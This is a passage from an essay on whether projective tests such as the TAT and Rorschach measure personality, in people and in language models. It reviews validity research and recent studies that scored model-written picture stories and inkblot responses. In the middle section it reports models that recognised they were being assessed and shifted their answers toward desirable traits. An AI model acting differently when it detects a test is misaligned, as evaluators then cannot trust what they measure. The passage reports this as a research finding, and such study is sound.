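"Independent" is slightly too strong, though. Thrash and Elliot (2002) found a significant correlation between implicit and self-attributed achievement motives, and the overall estimate of 0.130 is clearly above zero.

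A low correlation with questionnaires is also weak evidence for a hidden motive, because scores from a random number generator would correlate even less. To tell a hidden motive from noise, researchers have to show that the story scores predict something else.

### What free responses predict in people

Spangler's meta-analysis gives the best evidence that free responses show what questionnaires miss about motives. TAT measures were especially good at predicting what people did spontaneously when the task itself offered a challenge, while questionnaires were especially good at predicting more deliberate behaviour in response to social cues to achieve. Random scores would not have predicted either kind of behaviour. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Achievement Needs* cites Spangler and a 2004 meta-analysis as confirming that TAT scores correlate with performance, including career success. Critics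 writing in APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum* call the TAT evidence overstated, but even they accept that Spangler's measures agreed with two classes of real-world achievement.

*The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, 2013) is the largest favourable review of the Rorschach and covers the 65 main variables in the Comprehensive System. The variables had a mean correlation of 0.27 with external criteria, such as observers' ratings and psychiatric diagnoses, and 0.08 with what people reported about themselves. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, someone above the median on a typical Rorschach variable would be above the median on the external criterion about 59% of the time, and on the self-report about 53% of the time.

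The projective view predicts this pattern, since the scores correlate more strongly with outside evidence about people than with people's accounts of themselves. But a correlation of 0.27 is modest, and it averages over large differences between variables. Mihura and colleagues judged the support excellent for 13 variables, good for 17 and modest for 10. Another 13 had little or no support, and 12 had no relevant studies. They describe their findings as less positive than those in the system's manual.

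The best-supported variables mostly measure perception and thinking, such as the Perceptual-Thinking Index, which psychologists use to look for disordered thought. The Egocentricity Index and the Isolation Index, whose names sound more like personality traits, were among the least supported. Wood, Garb and colleagues (2015), long-standing critics of the test, accept the evidence for four categories of cognitive scores but dispute the review's treatment of the others. Some of the test's supporters had already published a replacement for the Comprehensive System in 2011. Mihura and Meyer (2018), in *Introduction to R-PAS*, present it as an answer to the major criticisms of the older system.

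Free responses can reveal things about people that self-reports miss, and the evidence is strongest for scores that resemble measures of cognitive ability. If the same holds for language models, a projective test might mainly measure how capable a model is.

### Why the argument might be stronger for models

When applied to language models, the argument for free responses doesn't have to assume an unconscious. A model describes itself when it answers a questionnaire, while an open task records something the model does. If researchers use "trait" only for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, as Ye and colleagues do, the open task looks like the more direct measure.

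Supporters of free-response tests object that well-known questionnaires are probably in the training data, along with their scoring keys and many people's discussions of their answers. A model may then reproduce a typical answer that has little to do with how it behaves elsewhere. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, chose the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) partly for this reason. They argue that its pictures have limited availability online and no correct answers, so a model is less likely to repeat memorised text.

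Their argument is stronger for open tasks in general than for the original TAT pictures, which date from the 1930s and have a large published literature. Wang and colleagues generated new pictures and inkblots because they thought the classic projective tests were also in the training data.

Models also seem to recognise when they are taking a test. Dzega and colleagues cite work by Salecha and colleagues, who gave personality questions to models including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Once the models had seen enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them, their answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait, for example towards more extraversion and less neuroticism. *When AI Takes the Couch* similarly reports that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave answers that indicated few symptoms.

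The remaining complaint about questionnaires is that training chatbots to be agreeable and reassuring may push their self-descriptions towards what people approve of, even when the model has not recognised a test. Asking for a story about a picture is meant to avoid this, because the model doesn't have to describe itself and there is no obviously desirable answer. However, a model can recognise a famous projective test as easily as a famous questionnaire, and it can also tell a socially acceptable story.

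### Fifteen models write picture stories

The most thorough attempt to use the TAT on language models is the February 2026 study by Dzega and colleagues. They argue that earlier tests used written questions, so nobody could tell whether the answers reflected the model or the wording of the items. They used pictures to try to avoid this problem.

The 15 models came from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. Each model wrote three stories for every combination of seven standard TAT pictures and three instruction wordings, which gave 63 stories per model and 945 in all. Each story came from a new conversation, so no model could refer back to its earlier stories.

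The judge models scored each story with the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, an established system for rating TAT stories. Each of its eight scales runs from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more mature functioning.

To choose the judges, the researchers used stories from the system's scoring guidelines, each with the average rating of two to eight trained people. They dropped two of the 92 stories that some candidate judges declined to rate, apparently because those stories involved physical intimacy and possible violence. They selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

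On the remaining 90 stories, the four judges' scores had Spearman correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 with the human ratings. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the judges and the people put the stories in broadly similar order. The judges' scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.59 to 0.66 points. When the judges rated the same story again, their scores agreed more closely with their own earlier ones, at 0.81 to 0.89. Dzega and colleagues call the judges' ratings "highly consistent" with those of human experts, which is a generous description of correlations in the 0.60s.

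Each judge then rated every new story three times, and the researchers averaged all the ratings. They report the averages for the eight scales in three groups, so the table gives the range for each scale's group.

| Scale | What it rates in the story | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of social causality | Insight into why people act as they do | 6.23–6.36 |
| Complexity of representations | Depth in the portrayal of people | 6.23–6.36 |
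| Identity and coherence of self | A clear and consistent sense of self | 6.23–6.36 |
| Affective quality | Emotional tone | 5.96–5.98 |
| Investment in relationships | How much people value and engage with each other | 5.96–5.98 |
| Investment in moral standards | Commitment to values | 4.92–5.54 |
| Aggressive impulses | How people experience and manage aggression | 4.92–5.54 |
| Self-esteem | Self-worth and confidence | 4.92–5.54 |

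The overall scores, averaged across the eight scales, ranged from 5.1 to 6.7.

| Model | Family | Overall score | Also a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT | 6.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT | 6.5 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude | 6.2 | Yes |
| o4-mini | GPT | 6.1 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 6.0 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT | 5.9 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini | 5.9 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT | 5.8 | Yes |
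| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini | 5.8 | No |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT | 5.6 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude | 5.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini | 5.6 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama | 5.5 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama | 5.2 | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Llama | 5.1 | No |

The wording of the instruction made little difference on average. It had a detectable effect on two of the eight scales (p = 0.016 and 0.034), but neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for eight tests. Some individual models showed differences on up to five scales.

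The picture mattered more. Stories about card 14, a silhouette against a bright window, averaged 5.47, and those about card 3BM, a figure huddled on the floor near a gun, averaged 5.67. People also tend to score lower on these two cards. Such differences are normal for this kind of test. Schultheiss and Brunstein had 428 people write about six pictures and found that the pictures differed strongly in how much power, achievement and affiliation imagery they drew out. The models' match with people could come from the pictures themselves or from what the models had learned about these cards.

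### What the scores support

The main text reports no null, random or scrambled stories, so the level of the scores is hard to interpret. This affects the conclusion that the models handle aggression badly. Their average for aggression was at least 4.92, well above the middle of a seven-point scale, and Dzega and colleagues describe the ratings in general as good to excellent. These judges might also give about 5 for aggression to a story about a picnic where nobody is angry. If so, the models' average would show only that their stories contained little aggression. Scoring a few dozen such stories would have settled this.

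The human benchmark shows that the judges can rank stories written by people, but not how they treat the more polished stories that language models write. The two omitted stories also contained the kind of material most needed to test the aggression scale.

Another study suggests that score levels can depend heavily on the procedure. Kundu and Goswami used the same eight scales to score stories that GPT-4o wrote about 30 TAT pictures, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Most of GPT-4o's scores were between 3 and 5, while the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 5.9 in the 2026 study. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and judges, so the cause is unclear, but a gap of one or two points is about as large as the whole range across the 15 models.

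All four judges were also among the models being judged, and they may have favoured their own stories. Each judge contributes a quarter of the average, so GPT-5 would have to overrate its own stories by 6.4 points to create its 1.6-point lead over the lowest Llama model, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. But overrating by 0.4 points would be enough to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of o4-mini.

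Judges may also favour models from their own family. The GPT and Claude models averaged about 6.0, and the Gemini and Llama models about 5.5. This gap could come from favouritism, a shared taste in prose or a real difference in the stories. Recomputing the ranking without each judge's ratings of its own family would help separate these explanations.

The most serious difficulty is that scores rise with capability. Dzega and colleagues report that newer and larger models consistently outperform older and smaller ones within each family. In their figures, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the newer Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-4o mini scored above GPT-4.1. Still, the general trend is clear enough, with GPT-5 scoring highest and an older Llama model lowest.

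A more mature personality could produce this trend, but so could better storytelling. A capable writer gives characters understandable motives, connects events and keeps characters consistent, all of which raise scores on the three highest-scoring scales. Dzega and colleagues note that in people, scores for complexity and social causality correlate with intelligence test scores. They also say the trend is consistent with the general finding that more capable models write richer and more coherent stories. Both explanations make the observed scores about equally likely, so the scores are little evidence for one over the other. The narrow confidence intervals do not help distinguish them, because a model's storytelling skill should be as repeatable as a personality trait.

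In studies of people, researchers separated motives from noise by checking whether test scores predicted behaviour outside the test. The 2026 study has no such criterion. A useful one would be how the same models handle hostile users or moral disagreements in ordinary conversations, preferably after accounting for the models' general capability.

Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that using a human test on language models stretches its constructs, that the results depend on a fixed set of cards and prompts, and that automated scoring cannot fully replace clinical judgement. They suspect that the low scores for aggression, self-esteem and moral standards partly reflect social desirability, because developers train models to avoid hostile content and the models may have recognised the test. Indirect tests were supposed to avoid this problem. The researchers had no condition that relaxed the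 models' training to avoid hostile content, so they cannot distinguish avoidance from an inability to write about conflict. They also did not analyse the content of the stories, and they list this as a way to check whether the scores reflect real differences in the narratives or only surface features of the text.

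## The case that the scorer supplies the trait

Sceptics of projective tests accept that people answer them differently, but doubt that the trait a psychologist reports was in the answer. It may come from the psychologist's own associations, or from scoring practices that turn almost any record into a sign of something. A psychologist using such practices would find a personality in a language model whether or not it had one. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed the relation between the test material and the trait, then asked observers what they saw.

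### Symptoms assigned to drawings at random

Loren and Jean Chapman ran the best-known experiments of this kind, which Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) recount in *Illusory Correlation*. The first, from 1967, used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a psychologist infers personality from the way someone draws a human figure. The Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing go with which symptoms and traits. Of these psychologists, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Manuals for the test listed similar signs, although many earlier studies had found no such relations.

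The Chapmans then showed students a series of drawings. Each came with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements described six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to features of drawings, but the Chapmans assigned them to the drawings at random. When asked afterwards which features had gone with which symptoms, the students named the same pairs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worries about manliness.

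The second experiment, from 1969, concerned supposed signs of homosexuality in answers to the Rorschach inkblots. American psychiatry still classified homosexuality as a disorder. Most clinicians said that gay men more often saw things such as feminine clothing, genitals or figures of uncertain sex. The Chapmans again gave students inkblot answers paired with statements about the people who had given them, and arranged the pairs so that the two were uncorrelated. The students still reported that gay men more often gave the answers the clinicians had named.

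Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, in which observers report a relation that is absent, weaker than they say, or reversed. The students had no patients to learn from, so the signs probably came from the everyday meanings of the words. Loren Chapman had seen the same effect with plain word pairs. According to OpenJDM's *Illusory correlations*, students who saw every pair equally often thought that "lion-tiger" had appeared more often than "hat-tiger".

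Selective memory may add to the effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 drawings have unusual eyes, 30 of the 100 carry the label "suspicious", and the two are unrelated. The label will appear on about 6 of the 20 drawings with unusual eyes and 24 of the other 80, which is 30% in both groups. But people tend to notice the 6 hits and neglect the rest, and the hits alone look like evidence that unusual eyes and the label are related.

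Training doesn't reliably protect against illusory correlations. Dowling and Graham (1976) paired descriptions of behaviour with scales from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, so that no description went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates reported a relation for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test reported one for nine. Other researchers found illusory correlations in sentence completion tests and handwriting analysis. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) paired handwriting samples at random with invented personality profiles.

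These experiments are about what observers believe a sign means. The objection therefore applies when a person chooses the signs or interprets the count, but not when someone only counts the human figures in a record. Most rubrics for language models are open to it. A rubric that gives a higher depression score for dark imagery may sound right only because "dark" and "depressed" go together in ordinary speech. The coding rules for the Picture Story Exercise are less open to the objection, because researchers derived them from experiments that aroused the motive being scored.

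### One sketch for 39 students

Test users have often defended their interpretations by pointing out that the people they describe agree with them. Bertram Forer tested this defense in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 psychology students a form about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, having told them it could reveal personality. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

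All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer took most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Before they learned of the trick, the students rated the test and the sketch from 0 to 5. Both ratings averaged about 4.3. Only one student rated the test below 4, and only five rated the sketch below 4.

The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted an average of 10.2 as true. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Even the least popular statement, that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, was accepted by 12 students. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the test that had supposedly produced it 4.

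Forer had no comparison group that received sketches written from their own forms, so the experiment cannot show that a real interpretation would have done no better. But it does provide a baseline for this kind of validation, because the procedure gave a rating of about 4.3 when the description contained no information about the individual. A statement that nearly everyone accepts has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For a chatbot, "curious, eager to help and uncomfortable with conflict" would be such a statement, because readers could recognise one chatbot in it as easily as the next.

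### Matching records to people

Forer thought a test should have to make predictions that distinguish one person from another. Psychologists could already check this with the matching method, in which a judge receives several people's test records, or interpretations of them, and has to pair them with the same people's case histories, given in a different order. Forer's sketch would fail because it was identical for everyone, so the judge would have no way to choose.

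With *n* people, a guessing judge has a 1 in *n* chance of pairing any one record correctly, so the expected number of correct pairs is *n* × 1/*n* = 1, however many people there are. With five people there are 120 possible orders. Eleven of these have at least three correct pairs, so a guesser does that well about 9% of the time, and gets all five right 1 time in 120. One set of five is therefore very little evidence, and researchers need many sets or larger ones.

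Philip Vernon reviewed the matching method's use in personality research in 1936. *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936) compared several competing ways to calculate whether a result exceeded chance. Forer reports that matching studies had found "fairly high validity" for trained clinicians' inferences from projective tests, though not for the claims of people who read character from handwriting without a standard method. Sceptics have to account for the clinicians' success, because someone who always supplied the same traits would match at chance.

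A judge can correctly match a story about a shipyard to the case history of a welder without learning anything about the welder's anxiety. Success also depends on the cases, since a judge can separate a withdrawn patient from a talkative student far more easily than two similar students. Matching above chance therefore shows that a record contains information about its author, but not that a particular score from the record measures the trait it is named for. The comparison of personas by Zhang and colleagues has the same limit.

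One way to avoid this problem is to compare trait ratings directly. In *Effect of personality traits on matching dolls and their makers*, participants rated the personalities of 16 dolls and 16 students from photographs. The researchers then correlated each doll's ratings with those of its maker and of other students. Among the matched pairs, more correlations were positive than negative. Few participants objected that dolls have no personality, and those who did could rate the maker instead. The rest apparently found it natural enough to answer ten personality questions about a doll.

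### Longer records give more to score

The experiments with random and identical material show that observers can supply a trait. Scoring systems with fixed rules should leave less room for this, but they have faults of their own. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, found support for a small number of Rorschach and TAT scores but none for the large majority.

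The simplest fault is that people who say more give the scorer more chances to find signs of a trait. The standard Rorschach lets people give as many answers as they like. Suppose two people are equally likely to mention something morbid, with a 5% chance in each answer, and three morbid answers count as a warning sign. The person who gives 14 answers has about a 3% chance of reaching three, while the person who gives 28 has about a 16% chance.

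In real records from psychiatric patients, Gregory Meyer found that the number of answers a person gave correlated at 0.25 with the Rorschach's suicide index and at 0.60 with its index of hypervigilance. He estimated that about 70% of the shared variation in Rorschach scores comes from the number of answers. More intelligent people tend to give more answers, so they may also look more disturbed.

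The Comprehensive System uses ratios and adjustments for some of its scores, as its defenders reply, but Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that many are unadjusted. Fixing the number of answers is a better solution. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman built a test with 45 inkblots and one answer for each, and Meyer later proposed exactly two answers for each of the original ten. Clinicians largely ignored both. Bill Kinder, who edited a leading assessment journal, objected that limiting the answers would require new norms and new evidence of validity. Despite this objection, the instructions for the Comprehensive System's 2011 replacement ask for two or three answers to each card.

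Researchers can impose a length limit on a language model much more easily than on a patient. Converting counts to percentages also helps, provided the score has no threshold like the one in the example.

### Norms that make ordinary people look disturbed

A scorer can count responses correctly and still report a disorder because the norms are wrong. In a study of 123 Californians who were not psychiatric patients, about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Comprehensive System's Schizophrenia Index, and 29% saw at least one reflection in the Rorschach blots, which the system treated as a rare sign of narcissism. Wood and colleagues then combined 32 other studies of people who were not patients, and these people also scored as more disturbed than the norms.

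Nobody could establish why. The norms rested largely on studies from John Exner's own workshops, and critics who asked for the manuscripts learned that they were not available in a form he could release.

Irving Weiner, a supporter of the Rorschach and a former editor of the same journal as Kinder, defended those norms in 1998. He argued that the size and diversity of the samples gave the test better standards than most others had. That defence was hard to maintain after the Californian results, and the 2011 system replaced the old norms with new ones from several countries. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*, a study that used the new system, describes it as the most valid and reliable way to give the test. The new norms remove this error for people, but they don't show what an ordinary language model's record looks like.

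### Raters who agree and are wrong

The clinicians who linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness agreed with one another almost completely. Lilienfeld and colleagues give an even clearer example from one of their own studies. Raters scored TAT stories for how far into the future the storyteller looks, and they agreed perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.00. Yet the score was almost unrelated to a long list of personality and symptom measures. The strongest evidence against it is that it also didn't correlate with other measures of how far ahead people look.

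Agreement between scorers was also lower than supporters had claimed. Exner claimed it was 0.85 or above for every score in the Comprehensive System. Acklin and colleagues had two trained graduate students score 20 clinical and 20 non-clinical records on about 95 variables. Median agreement was in the low 0.80s, but about half the variables fell below 0.85 and the lowest was around 0.20. Agreement on the Schizophrenia Index was 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in the other.

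Acklin and colleagues considered agreement above 0.60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept 0.60 as a minimum for comparing groups, but want at least 0.80 for decisions about individuals. Meyer's review of earlier studies found a higher median of 0.89, but it measured agreement on groups of scores, which can hide poor agreement on a single score.

Low agreement between raters limits validity, because random disagreement weakens a score's correlation with everything else. High agreement removes that limit, but the score can still have any level of validity, including none.

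### Stories that do not agree with each other

Need for achievement often appears in some of a person's stories and not in others, though a strong need should appear to some degree in all of them. Entwisle's 1972 review of the main TAT scoring system for achievement found that internal consistency, which measures how well the parts of a test agree, rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. Raters usually agreed with each other at 0.80 to 0.90, so the low consistency came from the stories and not the coding. When people retook the test after several weeks, their two scores typically correlated at about 0.30.

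Phebe Cramer, who defends the TAT, replies that each card is a different situation and was never meant to work like an item on a questionnaire. Lilienfeld and colleagues answer that adding the card scores into one total assumes they all measure the same thing. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who reports a single achievement score.

Another defence is that people may think they are supposed to write a new story at the retest. Winter and Stewart tested this in 1977 with scores for the need for power. Scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.61 when they asked for similar stories and at 0.27 when they asked for different ones, as the defence predicts. Kraiger and colleagues then found the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.38 for similar stories and 0.52 for different ones. With no instruction, the correlation was 0.02.

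A score with poor internal consistency can still be useful. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with an outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.35 therefore allows correlations of up to 0.59, which is high enough for the modest relations with behaviour that Spangler's meta-analysis found. Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, accuse Lilienfeld and colleagues of a slanted review that dwells on misuse. Their criticism has some merit for achievement, where the outside evidence is better than the internal consistency would suggest. But low reliability makes any one person's score very uncertain.

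Low consistency is easy to remedy with language models. If four stories have a consistency of 0.35, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that about 30 comparable stories would raise it to 0.80. Few people would write that many, but a model can do it in minutes. More stories would not, however, correct a scorer that reads the trait into all of them.

### Many scores and flexible readings

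A Rorschach record can yield more than 100 scores. If a researcher tested 100 scores that were unrelated to depression or to each other, about five would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, and the chance of at least one being significant would be over 99%. A paper that reported only those five would look convincing.

Lilienfeld and colleagues looked for selective reporting in studies that used projective tests to detect child sexual abuse. Published studies showed markedly larger effects than unpublished ones, and independent teams had repeated almost none of the findings. Lilienfeld and colleagues therefore count a score as supported only if several rigorous studies by independent researchers consistently link it to a specific symptom, behaviour or trait.

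Clinicians also have freedom in how they interpret a score. If someone who tells aggressive stories behaves aggressively, the test appears to be right, but if they behave meekly, a clinician can say that they are aggressive underneath and have built a defence against it. Both outcomes then fit the score, so neither is evidence for it.

A rich record may make a reader less accurate. Wildman and Wildman (1975) asked clinical psychologists to tell psychiatric patients from nurses of similar age and education. They were right 57% of the time with the TAT alone, 88% with the MMPI alone and 80% with both, so adding the TAT to the MMPI lowered their accuracy.

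The best defence of the Rorschach has been to examine its scores one at a time, as Mihura, Meyer and colleagues did. Their review led Howard Garb and his co-authors to withdraw his earlier call for psychologists to stop using the test in clinics and courts, but only for the cognitive scores. The sceptical case is therefore weaker against scores for disordered thinking than against scores for narcissism, self-esteem or hidden aggression. Researchers who give these tests to language models are usually interested in the second group.

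### Ten inkblots and three language models

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the full Rorschach to three models that accept images: OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study matters here because it reports its procedure openly and shows several of the old faults.

The researchers showed each model the ten cards once, through its public interface with default settings. They asked the standard question, "What might it be?", then asked where in the blot the model saw the object and what made it look that way. In pilot trials, Grok 3 and Gemini had sometimes named nothing the researchers could code, so the researchers prepared a fallback prompt asking the model to respond "as a human test-taker" and to say what the picture reminded it of. They had to use it with both models.

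| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that worked | Standard | Fallback | Fallback |
| Responses | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Used the whole blot | 13 (87%) | 9 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Saw human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Used colour alone | 1 (7%) | 0 (0%) | 5 (25%) |
| Mentioned people | 7 (47%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

Gemini gave twice as many responses as Grok 3, so length is again a problem. Csigó and Cserey rightly report percentages as well as counts, but their discussion still credits GPT-4o with the most frequent human content. GPT-4o leads by count, seven to five, but Grok 3 is slightly ahead as a share of responses.

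Each model was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would change in a second run. Even if every response were independent, the gap in human movement between GPT-4o and Grok 3 could easily be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.68). Gemini's preference for details over whole blots is much too large to be explained by chance under the same assumption. The fallback prompt cannot explain it either, because Grok 3 had the same prompt and used the whole blot nine times out of ten. The preference may reflect a real difference between the models or just a difference between two conversations.

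The prompt is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the memories. Grok 3 wrote that one card reminded it of art projects "we did in school", after the researchers had asked it to answer as a human and say what the picture reminded it of. An invented memory would be a symptom in a patient, but Grok 3 was close to following instructions. The instructions don't fully explain the memories, though, because GPT-4o mentioned childhood stories after the standard question, and Gemini produced no memories after the fallback.

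Csigó and Cserey coded the responses together and reached a consensus, but they didn't measure how often they had agreed before reaching it. Their study therefore lacks even the limited reassurance that a measure of agreement can provide.

Csigó and Cserey asked a model from Anthropic to count and summarise the features of the same transcripts. It got several counts wrong and described the three models' responses as harmonious and well regulated. When Csigó and Cserey read the transcripts as if people had produced them, they saw patterns that clinicians would associate with paranoid sensitivity and with fantasies of narcissism and power. They took Gemini's five pure colour responses as a possible sign of poor emotional control, whereas the Anthropic model had found Gemini's emotions well controlled.

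The scorers drew opposite conclusions from identical text, so at least one of them supplied something the text did not settle. The study cannot show which. The clinicians relied on norms and signs developed for humans, but the study had no human participants and did not check whether those signs mean anything in a model. The clinicians could also draw on many kinds of score, including scores for masks, wizards, emojis and follow-up questions.

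Csigó and Cserey attribute the responses to patterns in the training data, habits of conversation and the companies' safety rules. They do not claim that the models are paranoid or narcissistic, and they reject any reading of the responses as evidence of an "inner world". When two of the models described something aggressive and then offered a gentler alternative, the researchers noted that a clinician might call this a defence in a patient, but suggested that the interface was a likelier cause. They recommend repeated runs, new inkblots that the models cannot have seen in training, and human comparison data.

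A control stimulus would be a useful addition, and one already exists for people. *Attachment style dimensions are associated with neural activation* showed 27 people both the Rorschach blots and plain polygons. Participants gave an average of 18.4 responses to the blots and 13.7 to the polygons. Human movement appeared 3.5 times per person for the blots and never for the polygons, so people don't produce this code when describing just any shape. If GPT-4o also saw human movement in polygons, its seven human movement responses would be weak evidence of how it reads an inkblot.

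## The view that beating a baseline is necessary but not enough

If GPT-4o, like the human participants, reported moving people in the Rorschach inkblots but none in plain polygons, its human-movement score would exceed its baseline. The score might reflect something like imagination, but it might also reflect published Rorschach answers in the model's training data, where moving people are common. Comparing the inkblots with polygons can't separate these explanations, because the training data would include few such answers about polygons.

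Researchers who take the construct-validity position generalise from cases like this. They argue that a score must exceed every relevant baseline to count as evidence of a trait, but may still measure something else when it does. Real answers differ from baseline texts in many ways besides the trait, and any of those differences could explain the gap in scores.

Length may explain some scores that beat a baseline. In Contreras's study, judge models rated 25 models for verbosity, defined as disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help. The judges' average ratings correlated at 0.87 with words per answer, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. An empty baseline text could not have revealed this, because it is both short and free of disclaimers. Writing skill could similarly explain the scores for the picture stories described earlier, since the more capable models generally got the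 more mature scores.

Role-play is harder to exclude. *MindShift* (2025) prompted language models with psychological biases and gave them the MMPI. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time for strong positive biases, and 95% to 97% for negative ones. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality in language models. The result shows that the scales respond to instructions about what to be like, but an actor who isn't depressed would also raise the depression score by playing a depressed patient.

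### What construct validity requires

The classic statement of the position is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The idea of construct validity came from a subcommittee of the American Psychological Association that was studying how test standards should apply to projective techniques. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to be reflected in test performance.

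An employer who uses a block-assembly test cares only whether it predicts performance at work, and can check that. There is no such criterion for "compulsive rigidity". A psychiatrist's rating has no special claim to be the truth against which to judge a test of it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting the dots in a test figure may be just as good a sign of rigidity. Human ratings of a chatbot's anxiety are likewise another fallible measure.

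Cronbach and Meehl show how to validate a test without a criterion. In their invented example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation until someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition. Ambitious students should sweat over a failed exam but not necessarily over a threat to their money, so measuring how much students sweat under a financial threat would help to distinguish the two explanations.

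In further findings, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, since a measure of ambition should correlate with career plans. Confidence that X measures anxiety depends on whether the theory of anxiety explains the correlations researchers found and does not predict the ones they failed to find.

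On this view, beating a baseline rules out one alternative explanation for the scores, such as that the judge scores any fluent prose as lonely. A researcher would still want the loneliness scores to agree with another measure of loneliness, and not to rise with length or literary polish.

Many tests for people have not met this standard either. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that it is unclear which criteria a measure has to meet, so even a replicable finding may be false if its measures lack construct validity. A questionnaire's long use with people is therefore weak evidence that it is valid for them, let alone for models.

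### Two traits measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general idea into a test that researchers can run. They treat every measure as a combination of a trait and a method. For example, a score from a judged free answer reflects both the trait the question is meant to measure and whatever judged free answers have in common. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among these scores.

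In an invented example, a researcher scores 200 chatbot personas for loneliness and curiosity using two methods. In one, a judge model scores free answers, and in the other, a fixed key scores answers to multiple-choice scenarios. Unknown to the researcher, 20% of the variation in each judged score comes from the trait, 60% from how expressively the persona writes, and 20% from random error. For the multiple-choice scores, 60% comes from the trait and 40% from random error. Loneliness, curiosity and expressiveness are unrelated.

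When two scores have only one source of variation in common, their correlation is the square root of the product of the proportions of variance it explains in each score. The two loneliness scores therefore correlate at √(0.20 × 0.60), or about 0.35. The two judged scores have only expressiveness in common, so they correlate at √(0.60 × 0.60), or 0.60.

| | Loneliness, judged | Curiosity, judged | Loneliness, scenarios | Curiosity, scenarios |
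|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, judged | (0.80) | | | |
| Curiosity, judged | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Loneliness, scenarios | 0.35 | 0.00 | (0.60) | |
| Curiosity, scenarios | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | (0.60) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how well each score would correlate with a repeat of the same measurement. These are higher for the judged scores.

Campbell and Fiske first ask for convergent validity, which means that two methods of measuring the same trait should agree. The judged loneliness score passes this test, with a correlation of 0.35 that is modest but clearly above zero. It also passes their next test, because that correlation is higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are zero here.

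The judged loneliness score fails the next requirement, that scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. It correlates at 0.35 with the other loneliness score and at 0.60 with judged curiosity. (A final requirement, that the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.) The problem shows up only in the matrix. The score is reliable, contains some real information about loneliness, and would probably beat a baseline of passages about ferns, because those passages are not expressive. Yet it correlates at 0.77 with expressive writing and only 0.45 with loneliness.

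Real tests often do worse. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The children apparently rated different traits according to their general opinion of each classmate.

An older test of "social intelligence" had a problem similar to that of the picture stories. Its sense of humour section correlated more strongly with a vocabulary test (0.40) than with two other sections of the same test (0.30 and 0.31). Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data totally fail to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

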